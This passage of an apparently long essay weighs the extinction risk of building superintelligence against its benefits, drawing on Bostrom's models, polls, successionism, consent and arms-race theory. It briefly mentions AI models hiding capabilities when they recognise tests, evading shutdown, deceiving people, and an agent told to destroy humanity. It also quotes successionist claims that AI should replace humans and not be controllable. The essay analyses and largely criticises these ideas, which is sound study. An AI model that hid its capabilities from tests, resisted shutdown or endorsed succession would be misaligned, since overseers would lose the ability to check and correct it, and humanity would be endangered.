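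Because the model adds up expected years of life, it also treats a 30% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 30% of people as equally bad, provided the survivors get the same long lives. Most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 2.4 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. They might object less to the gamble, since nobody is singled out to die, but their reaction to the plan suggests that they care about more than average life expectancy. The next section covers who has the right to impose either one on others.

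### Older people and the risk

People with little time left have less to lose. Someone with *L* years left who stands to gain 20 more breaks even at a risk of 20/(*L* + 20). A person with 5 years left should therefore accept a risk of up to 80%, and a person with 60 years left only 25%.

The contrast between people with 5 and 60 years left almost disappears if success brings 1,400 years of life, because both numbers are tiny by comparison. It returns once people can choose to wait, since a person with 5 years left will probably die during a long delay. The last column below shows the timing formula's results for people of different ages, assuming research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

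| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success adds 20 years | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Risk at which to stop waiting, if success brings 1,400 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% | 65% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% | 32% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 19% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% | 13% |

The same reasoning applies to people who are ill or very poor, who have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that a government that prioritizes the worst off should want superintelligence sooner.

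If people followed this logic, older people would be more willing than younger people to see AI built despite the danger. Polls don't clearly show this. In the June 2026 survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite age pattern. In its University of Wisconsin survey, 57% of adults aged 18 to 25 called AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

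These results conflict less than they appear to. The Wisconsin researchers asked about risks and benefits separately, and the oldest group was also the least likely to call AI very or extremely beneficial (20%). Older people tended to choose the middle answer to both questions, with 42% saying "somewhat risky" and 54% "somewhat beneficial". A person who sees moderate risks and moderate benefits may still say she is more concerned than excited if a pollster asks her to compare them. The Wisconsin interviews also took place in October 2025, eight months before the other survey, and public worry about AI may have grown in between.

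Neither question measures how much risk people would accept. A 75-year-old can be more worried about AI than a 25-year-old and still be more willing to accept the risk. Questions about policy come somewhat closer. In the AI Policy Institute survey, half of voters under 35 preferred mandatory government review of the most capable AI systems to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Younger voters were also less likely to want a guaranteed off switch (74%, against 86% overall). They therefore seem more willing to go without safeguards, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. In the Fox News poll, however, older voters were more likely to favour rapid development, though perhaps because of China.

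Bostrom could still be right despite the lack of a clear pattern, because he describes what would be in people's interest, not what they want. He notes that an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and that people of different ages may disagree about how dangerous AI is. But the lack of a pattern does suggest that few Americans think about AI mainly as a way to live longer. If many did, the oldest would probably be the most excited, and in the June survey only 12% of them were more excited than concerned.

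Some people may also feel that a life of 70 or 80 years is complete and that centuries more would add little. On that view, superintelligence offers less benefit, and the young have more to lose than the old because they have not yet lived those 70 or 80 years. Bostrom thinks people who feel this way are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

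That study supports his claim that old people value their lives, but it is also evidence against large quality weights. If a year in poor health is worth at least 11/12 as much as a year in excellent health (*q*₀/*q*₁ ≥ 11/12), better health alone would justify a risk of at most about 8%. For these patients, the case for accepting a higher risk would have to rest almost entirely on living longer.

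### How much risk faster growth could justify

Superintelligence could also make people very rich. The economist Charles Jones studied that benefit in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

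The highest acceptable risk depends on whether AI only makes people richer or also lengthens their lives. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of life today is worth 100 points and that AI would make everyone ten times richer. If that raises the value of a year to 150 points, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 100/150, or 33%. If people already have most of what money can do for them, it may raise the value only to 105, and the limit falls to about 5%. The richer people already are, the lower the limit, because they gain less from more money and lose more by dying. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way, since each one can be enjoyed at the full 105 points. If AI also doubled people's remaining 40 years to 80, the limit would rise to 1 − (40 × 100)/(80 × 105), or 52%.

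Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a similar planner, who must decide whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, growth could reach 30%, but the AI may turn out to have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once. They measure well-being as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

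where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. The number *θ* sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *θ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never exceed 1/(*θ* − 1), however rich people become.

At a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if *θ* is 1. The limit falls to 0.28% if *θ* is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and to about 0.001% if *θ* is 2. They also consider AI that is safe at first but later causes extinction because nobody can correct its goals. With *θ* at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. If the danger grew with the economy, the planner would never develop the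 AI.

The planner would also give up a lot of consumption for safety. Even when *θ* is 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the risk were instead a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up about a quarter. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

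The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because the economy would be growing by 30% a year. Living on an eighth of one's income would be very hard at first, but such an economy grows eightfold in about seven years. In effect, the planner would delay everyone's enrichment by seven years to remove a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people who want AI built would probably agree to that.

The limit of 0.28% also depends on how well off people are assumed to be already. The published results fit a starting consumption of 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as if a person who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. At *θ* = 1.5, such a person has 99.5% of the highest well-being that any amount of money could bring, so growth can add very little. If the minimum were $1,000 a year instead, the acceptable risk under the same equations would be about 9%. That is still lower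 than many experts' estimates of the danger, but more than 30 times the published limit.

### Why the models disagree

The two papers differ most in how they treat ordinary death. In Bostrom's model, everyone now alive will soon be dead unless superintelligence saves them. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model looks after a population that continues indefinitely as new people replace those who die, so the model doesn't count a loss when one generation replaces another. Growiec and Prettner discuss whether AI might save lives, but by this they mean lowering the risk of human extinction from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They consider that risk tiny compared with the danger from AI.

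Changing this assumption removes nearly all of the difference. If their equations include Bostrom's death rates, 1 in 40 a year before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 a year after it, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 44%. Bostrom's own model gives the same limit with a 3% discount rate.

| Model | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| Growiec and Prettner, with *θ* = 1.5 | 0.28% |
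| The same, with a survival minimum of $1,000 a year | 9% |
| The same as the first row, with Bostrom's death rates | 44% |
| Bostrom, with a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| Bostrom, without discounting | 97% |

Higher incomes therefore do little to justify a serious risk of extinction, at least for people who already live comfortably. The argument depends on people living much longer. It gives no strong reason to accept a risk of even 10% for anyone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat ageing, or who thinks that the death of individuals matters much less than the survival of humanity. People who believe superintelligence would defeat ageing, and who give priority to those now alive, can consistently accept a risk several times higher.

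### Whether the public reasons this way

Many Americans agree that the benefits of AI are a reason to build it. In the Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, while 33.8% disagreed and 30.6% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 4.9% strongly agreed. Fewer people supported the stronger claim that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, with 27% agreeing and 44% disagreeing.

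Eom and colleagues found that 85.6% of the sample considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, so at least 21% must have held that view and also agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI. This resembles Bostrom's reasoning, but with a much smaller danger in mind. The questionnaire introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, and the published questions do not mention extinction.

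For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. In one, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created and said that developing it was a moral obligation to ourselves, our children and the future. Among the voters, 32% agreed with this statement and 31% disagreed.

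This statement does not mention extinction either, and it describes AI as "far from a risk that we should fear". Bostrom thinks the danger is serious but worth accepting, so a voter who shares his view would have good reason to reject the statement. Many of those who agreed with it may not believe in the danger.

Voters were somewhat more receptive to a statement by Altman that faster scientific progress would improve the quality of life; 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. This suggests that practical benefits persuade more people than talk of a duty to build AI.

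The AI Policy Institute asked about a choice closer to the one Bostrom describes. In its June survey, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Someone who accepted Bostrom's argument would be willing to go ahead without such proof if getting it took too long. The survey statement did not mention any harm from waiting, such as deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, so some people might have answered differently if it had.

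Pollsters could ask people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, doubts that the answers would be useful, because he expects the question to baffle most people. He adds that an advocate could insist that people are confused and would be better off with a rapid launch of AI, but he calls this paternalism.

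## How bad extinction would be, and who may accept the risk

A 10% chance of extinction can seem worth taking or outrageous, depending on whether we count the people who would otherwise live in future centuries. Bostrom leaves them out of his life-expectancy figures. Even if his figures are right, anyone who took that chance would still need the right to do so on behalf of eight billion other people.

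### Two ways to count the loss

On the person-affecting view, extinction is roughly as bad as the early death of everyone alive. On the impersonal view, it is worse because it also prevents every life that would have followed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom conservatively estimated the number of those lives at 10^16, or ten million billion, assuming that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century.

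A hypothetical AI has a 90% chance of adding 20 years to everyone's life and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected gain is 90% of 8 billion × 20 years, or 144 billion years of life. People now alive have about 40 years left each, so their expected loss is 10% of 8 billion × 40 years, or 32 billion years. On the person-affecting view, the gamble is worth taking. On the impersonal view, the expected loss also includes 10^17 years of future life, about 700,000 times the gain.

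The same figures give these limits on the acceptable risk:

| Whose lives count | If success adds 20 years | If success brings 1,400 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people now alive | 33% | 97% |
| Future people as well | about 1 in 6 million | about 1 in 90,000 |

The second row assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years, and that AI would not make those years any better. Without these assumptions, the impersonal view can favour building AI. If humanity has a 5% chance of destroying itself in some other way, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a 4% risk from AI is an improvement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons similarly. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that he calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2% because AI might save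 humanity from other threats.

But someone who takes the impersonal view has little reason to hurry. Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. She may want superintelligence eventually and still insist on much more safety research first, unless she expects another catastrophe in the meantime. The impersonal view therefore usually leads to conditional support, and the "build it anyway" stance is easier to defend on the person-affecting view.

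Both views have well-known problems. Derek Parfit raised one for the person-affecting view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country chooses a cheap energy policy, and centuries later its buried nuclear waste leaks and kills thousands. The policy also changed who had children with whom, so the victims would never have been born under a safer one. If we count only people who will exist whatever we choose, the victims' deaths don't count against the policy, which is hard to believe.

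Tiny probabilities are a problem for the impersonal view. Häggström gives the example of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive and 10 billion if Bostrom's future people count too. Some of Bostrom's other estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, are so large that even a risk of 10^−30 would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that whenever he crosses a street, he has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He has some sympathy for the impersonal view but now considers it an impractical detour, because he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI may kill everyone by 2030.

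### How ordinary people judge extinction

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because humanity could recover from the first war.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction by asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They counted respondents as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if those respondents saw a bigger difference between 80% and 100% than between no catastrophe and 80%. Other groups answered modified versions of the question.

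| Version of the question | UK public | US public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that the future will be long and very good | 77% | 67% |

The percentages exclude people who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order, between 8% and 22% of each group.

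Parfit was right about what most people think. If only deaths matter, their arithmetic is also right, since 80% of humanity is 6.4 billion people and the remaining 20% is 1.6 billion. But reading a short text about the long-term future roughly doubled the share who disagreed, so many respondents probably had no settled view. In an earlier study, the same researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a question close to the main point of dispute. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, near the midpoint.

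The last row of the table is a problem for people who want AI built because they expect it to bring a wonderful future. The better the future humanity could have, the more it loses by going extinct. If people could reach the same future more slowly and safely, their hope for it is a reason to be patient.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that about two thirds of its American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, neither of which fits the person-affecting view well. Yet Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight public goals, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

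They ranked it low even though they thought it possible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. They said the chance would have to reach a median of 30% and 40%, respectively, before prevention should be society's top priority. These were small online samples of 143 to 251 people, and the questions covered extinction from any cause. Still, many people evidently see a 5% chance of extinction as one serious problem among several, and they may well treat AI the same way.

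Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some respondents about a risk to a city of one million, to make the scale of extinction more vivid. The median chance at which respondents said extinction should become the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave it no more priority over healthcare or education than before. A short course in expected value had no effect on priorities either. So most people probably don't reach their views through calculations like those above, whichever lives they count.

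### Successionism

Successionists would not regard human extinction as a loss if the right kind of AI took over. They see AI as humanity's rightful heir, according to a Vox article quoted in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026).

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, is probably the most eminent defender of this view. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he has written that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The paper also attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs. In *The future of AI*, a summary of a talk, Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to Slashdot's *AI's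 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when a journalist asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He compared AIs to children, whom no parent would want to control with an off switch.

Dan Faggella goes further and makes succession a duty. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) takes him to mean that people should create a superior species and then step aside. Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post as a wish to replace humans. It could also be a comment on what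 purpose humans will turn out to have served, without a view on whether they should survive.

A successionist thinks a world of AIs without humans would be better than a world of humans without AI, so he would build AI even if he were certain that it would end humanity. Under the rule *p* < (*B* − *N*) / (*B* − *D*), the acceptable risk depends on *D*, the value of extinction. Most people set *D* far below *N*, the value of a world without advanced AI. A successionist sets *D* above *N*, which puts the limit above 100%. With *B* at 100, *N* at 50 and *D* at 60, for example, the limit is 125%.

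That holds only if the successor is good. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an unconscious AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art and does science only to make more paperclips. Successionists who care about minds and culture should be as horrified by this as anyone else, so they have their own reasons to want AI developed slowly. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, which makes it hard to check that a successor is worthy before it takes over.

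Sutton's argument from inevitability has a different weakness. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists its four steps: the world has no consensus on how things should be run, researchers will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. The last step is doubtful even among humans, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries. All four steps are predictions, and a person could accept them all and still conclude that humanity faces a disaster, because inevitable things can be bad. Death from old age has been inevitable so far, and Bostrom wants superintelligence largely to prevent it.

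The more serious philosophical support comes from the impersonal view, on which what matters is how many good lives there will be. If digital minds can live good lives, a future full of happy AIs may contain nearly everything of value. Someone can therefore hold the view that makes extinction look worst and still be untroubled by human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* criticises Bostrom's former institute at Oxford for playing down the harm of human extinction by sometimes separating threats to humans from threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs.

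One objection to replacing humanity with AI comes from Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), who hold in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They would consider a successor only if something else, such as an incurable virus, had already brought humanity close to extinction. On their view, people can plan for an AI successor without wanting humanity to end.

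Torres separates successionists from people who hope that humans will turn into something else, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Both groups may expect biological humans to disappear, but the second group wants to survive the change. Torres doubts that ordinary humans would last long beside the transformed ones, and so counts many of the second group as favouring extinction too, a label they would presumably reject. A third group would let AI govern humans. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

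Successionism seems to be very rare among the public, though no pollster appears to have asked about it directly. In Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, between 6.5% and 9.1% of respondents, only about a dozen people per survey, said human extinction would be good, and they were not asked whether AI should take humanity's place. Another 21% to 27% called extinction neither good nor bad.

In a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all (Teslo 2026, *Building an unpopular world*). Humans survive in the futures that the poll described, and people who reject living under AI are very unlikely to accept human extinction for its sake. Successionism can therefore explain very little of the support for continued development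 in polls. It matters mainly because some of the people who hold it are influential in AI research.

### Hostility and despair

Some people might want AI built because they hate humanity or have given up on it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined scenario in which the desire to kill everyone spreads, and lists possible motives, including revenge for genocide or environmental damage, a wish to end human suffering, and the feeling of power it would bring. In one of the few real examples, from 2023, someone told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity", though this may well have been a joke. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets.

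Psychologists measure a milder form of this hostility with the Need for Chaos scale, on which people rate their agreement with destructive statements. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* cites earlier work in which the most common score on the original seven-item version was the lowest possible. So destructive people are a small minority, and no survey seems to connect scores on the scale with views on AI. The roughly 7% who call extinction good may include some who despair of humanity, but those people may want humanity to end peacefully through falling birth rates. There is no good evidence that hatred or despair accounts for much support for AI.

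### Häggström's demand for consent

Even someone who correctly judges how bad extinction would be might have no right to risk it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge opening and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. In August 2025, Häggström compared the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He considers Altman's case worse because nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of lives are at stake instead of a few, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he would put at risk.

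Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't settle whether the risk was acceptable, just as landing safely wouldn't justify jumping the bridge. Häggström also gives the older example of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it almost certainly would not. Their report, published a year after the test, still called further work "highly desirable".

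In the 2025 paper, Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He calls the medical concept of informed consent, which lets each patient refuse, ill-suited to technologies that affect everyone. If each of eight billion people could veto such a technology, nobody could build it, and he accepts that such vetoes would have stopped much of the progress that made people rich. In his later essay on Bostrom, he says that at the very least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

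Developers could not meet this condition today, at least in the United States. In the Politico poll, 31% wanted development to continue, and in the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Voters are not well informed, either. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer knew what it could do to avoid being shut down. No one has asked the whole world, and it is unclear how anyone could, since billions of people live in countries without free elections. A global majority could also be wrong, and it could not speak for future generations, who, on the impersonal view, have the most to lose.

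Häggström also argues that Bostrom's models do not capture what people want, because they mostly count each person's own well-being. Bostrom considers that people care about one another, but treats this as largely cancelling out because the concern is usually mutual. That reasoning covers only people now alive. Häggström also cares about later generations, and many of Coleman and colleagues' respondents named a duty to them as a reason why extinction would be bad. This is a problem for Bostrom even if only existing people count, because extinction would defeat any wish they have for humanity to continue after their deaths, and extra years of life would not automatically make up for that.

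### Deaths from not building AI

Defenders of a fast launch can answer that delay also kills people without their consent, since the people whom superintelligence would have saved never agreed to wait.

Whether the two kinds of death are equivalent depends on whether harming people is worse than failing to save them. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not killed the patients who needed it. A government that forbids her to continue is harder to defend, because it stops someone who is willing to help. But governments often forbid help that endangers other people. A dying man may take an experimental drug that has a 10% chance of killing him, but his doctor may not release a gas that would cure him if it also has a 10% chance of killing the whole town.

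The reply succeeds against giving everyone a veto, but it doesn't justify letting a few companies decide. If either choice leads to deaths that someone has not agreed to, then "no deaths without consent" rules out both, and people need another way to decide. A vote is an obvious candidate, and close to what Häggström asks for.

### Risk limits in other fields

A second answer is that societies impose risks all the time without everyone's agreement, as when drivers endanger pedestrians and power stations endanger their neighbours. But regulators keep most of these risks very small. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a maximum risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public and treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more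 than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year.

| Risk | Chance of death per year |
| --- | --- |
| US goal for accidents at a nearby nuclear plant | about 1 in 2,000,000 |
| British level of broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| British maximum for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| A 2% extinction risk spread over ten years | about 1 in 500 |
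| A 10% extinction risk spread over ten years | about 1 in 100 |

A 10% risk over a decade is about 100 times the British maximum, and Aaronson's 2% is about 20 times. The British guidance is stricter still about accidents that kill many people at once. A single industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion per year for an accident that killed everyone. Nobody designed the guidance for extinction, so this shows only how far the risk from AI exceeds the risks that regulators normally allow.

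Bostrom's supporters could object that electricity is a much smaller benefit than a cure for ageing. About 1 in 130 people already die each year, so an extinction risk of 1 in 100 a year would roughly double the average person's chance of dying during that decade. Patients accept surgery with worse odds when the alternative is death, but they are deciding for themselves and can refuse.

Häggström warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's separately to each new AI model, because the risks can add up. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A nuclear regulator avoids this partly by requiring the operator to show that a plant is safe before it starts. Häggström wants AI developers to meet the same requirement, but he doubts that their present tests can show that a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers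 every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

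## The argument that someone will build it in any case

A developer who can't show that her system is safe may still say that if she stops, someone less careful will build it. She is then claiming both that someone will build superintelligence whatever we do and that it is better for us to build it than for a rival to.

The first claim alone supports only resignation. Someone who is sure a flood is coming may prepare for it without wanting it. The second claim adds a reason to build, because if it is true, our holding back would leave the world in worse hands.

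Both claims depend on who "we" are. If one American company stops, its American competitors will almost certainly continue. If the US government stops all of them, only foreign projects remain. If every government that could host such a project stops it, hardly anyone is left to build it. The argument is therefore strongest for a single engineer or company, and much weaker for a voter telling a pollster what the country or the world should do.

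### When building first is safer

Let *r*₁ be the probability of extinction if our side builds superintelligence and *r*₂ the probability if a rival does. Let *s* be the chance that the rival builds it if we stop. Stopping leaves a risk of *s* × *r*₂, so building is safer only if

*r*₁ < *s* × *r*₂.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if our side builds the AI and 20% if a rival does. If the rival is 90% likely to go ahead without us, stopping leaves an 18% risk, so building is safer. If the rival is only 40% likely to go ahead, stopping leaves an 8% risk and is safer. The two choices are equally dangerous when the rival is 50% likely to go ahead.

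Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable sets *s* at 100%. Even then, building it is safer only if our side is more careful than the rival.

The formula also assumes that the rival gives up, or can do no harm, once we have succeeded. If there is a 50% chance that the rival builds its own system afterwards, the total risk of building rises to 10% + 90% × 50% × 20%, or 19%. Stopping is then slightly safer, with a risk of 18%, even if the rival is 90% likely to continue.

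We can also easily overestimate *r*₂. A rival may be careless because it is trying to beat us, and could take more time if we dropped out. If its risk then fell to 10%, stopping would leave a risk of 9%, which would again be safer than building.

Nobody knows *s* or *r*₂ for China, the rival that Americans usually have in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The plan suggests a high *s*, although he made it while American companies were racing too. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin flatly rejects the idea that China would keep going if the United States slowed down (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin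 Wang Graylin*).

China slows its own companies for some purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), developers must register their models and test them before release, and models must answer at least 90% of questions on sensitive subjects "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval. But many of the questions concern political matters, such as incitement to subvert state power. The rules are evidence that Beijing can hold back a product, but we can infer little from them about whether a Chinese superintelligence would be more likely than an American one to escape control.

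### How a race raises the risk

The two sides also influence each other's risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.

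Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others, ranging from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are *n* teams with enmity *e*, and their abilities vary at random between 0 and *μ*. If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. At that level, no team gains by changing its precautions while the others keep theirs the same.

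The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, enough precautions remove the danger completely and teams care only about winning and avoiding disaster, so these results are not forecasts. But they show how teams that all prefer safety can end up taking large risks. More competitors and more hostility raise the risk. Better information does too, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front.

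When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a bigger lead allows more caution. In August 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. If he is right, the country could slow down somewhat without losing first place.

A race can thus undo the case for building. In the earlier example, with *s* at 90%, building is no longer safer if haste raises *r*₁ from 10% to above 18%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, the speed of China's projects today is poor evidence of what China would do if the United States stopped.

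An enforceable agreement lowers *s* instead. If a rival had a 90% chance of going ahead and inspectors could stop half of all attempts, *s* would fall to 45%, just low enough to make stopping safer at the original risks of 10% and 20%. Inspectors would not need to stop every attempt, and neither side would need to trust the other's promises.

### Fear of domination

Many people who want to win the race fear that a rival will build superintelligence successfully and use it to rule over them. This fear can justify building it even when doing so makes extinction more likely.

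Let *d* be how bad a rival's safe victory would be, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. It plays the same part as enmity in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. For simplicity, suppose that our own success and a world without superintelligence are equally good. Building is then the better choice if

*r*₁ < *s* × (*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₂) × *d*).

With the rival's extinction risk still at 20%, the table shows how likely the rival must be to go ahead without us before building is better:

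| How bad domination is, compared with extinction | Our risk is 10% | Our risk is 15% | Our risk is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not bad at all | 50% | 75% | never better |
| A tenth as bad | 36% | 54% | never better |
| Half as bad | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Equally bad | 10% | 15% | 30% |

Suppose someone thinks that domination by a rival would be half as bad as extinction, and that the rival is 90% likely to go ahead. He would build at a 30% risk of extinction, even though the risk would be only 18% if he stopped. He accepts the additional 12 percentage points, or almost a billion expected deaths, to avoid living under the rival.

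He would also need a much stricter treaty before he preferred to hold back. If the risk on our side were 10%, inspectors would have to stop more than 80% of the rival's attempts, compared with a little under half for someone who fears only extinction.

Whether *d* can be that large depends partly on which lives count. On the person-affecting view, a lifetime under a brutal foreign power might well be half as bad as an early death. On the impersonal view, extinction means the loss of all future generations, so domination is trivial by comparison unless it lasts forever. Some people fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent.

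*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that this fear may prevail in practice because defeat by a stronger opponent seems immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future, so governments care more about being ahead than about being safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which coming second seems infinitely bad. Investors normally wait when a project is volatile and irreversible, but in this case the players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers it possible that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

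### Whether both sides would rather stop

Game theorists disagree about whether each of two rivals would stop racing if the other did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the AI race this way. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop as long as the other stops too, and races only because it expects the other to.

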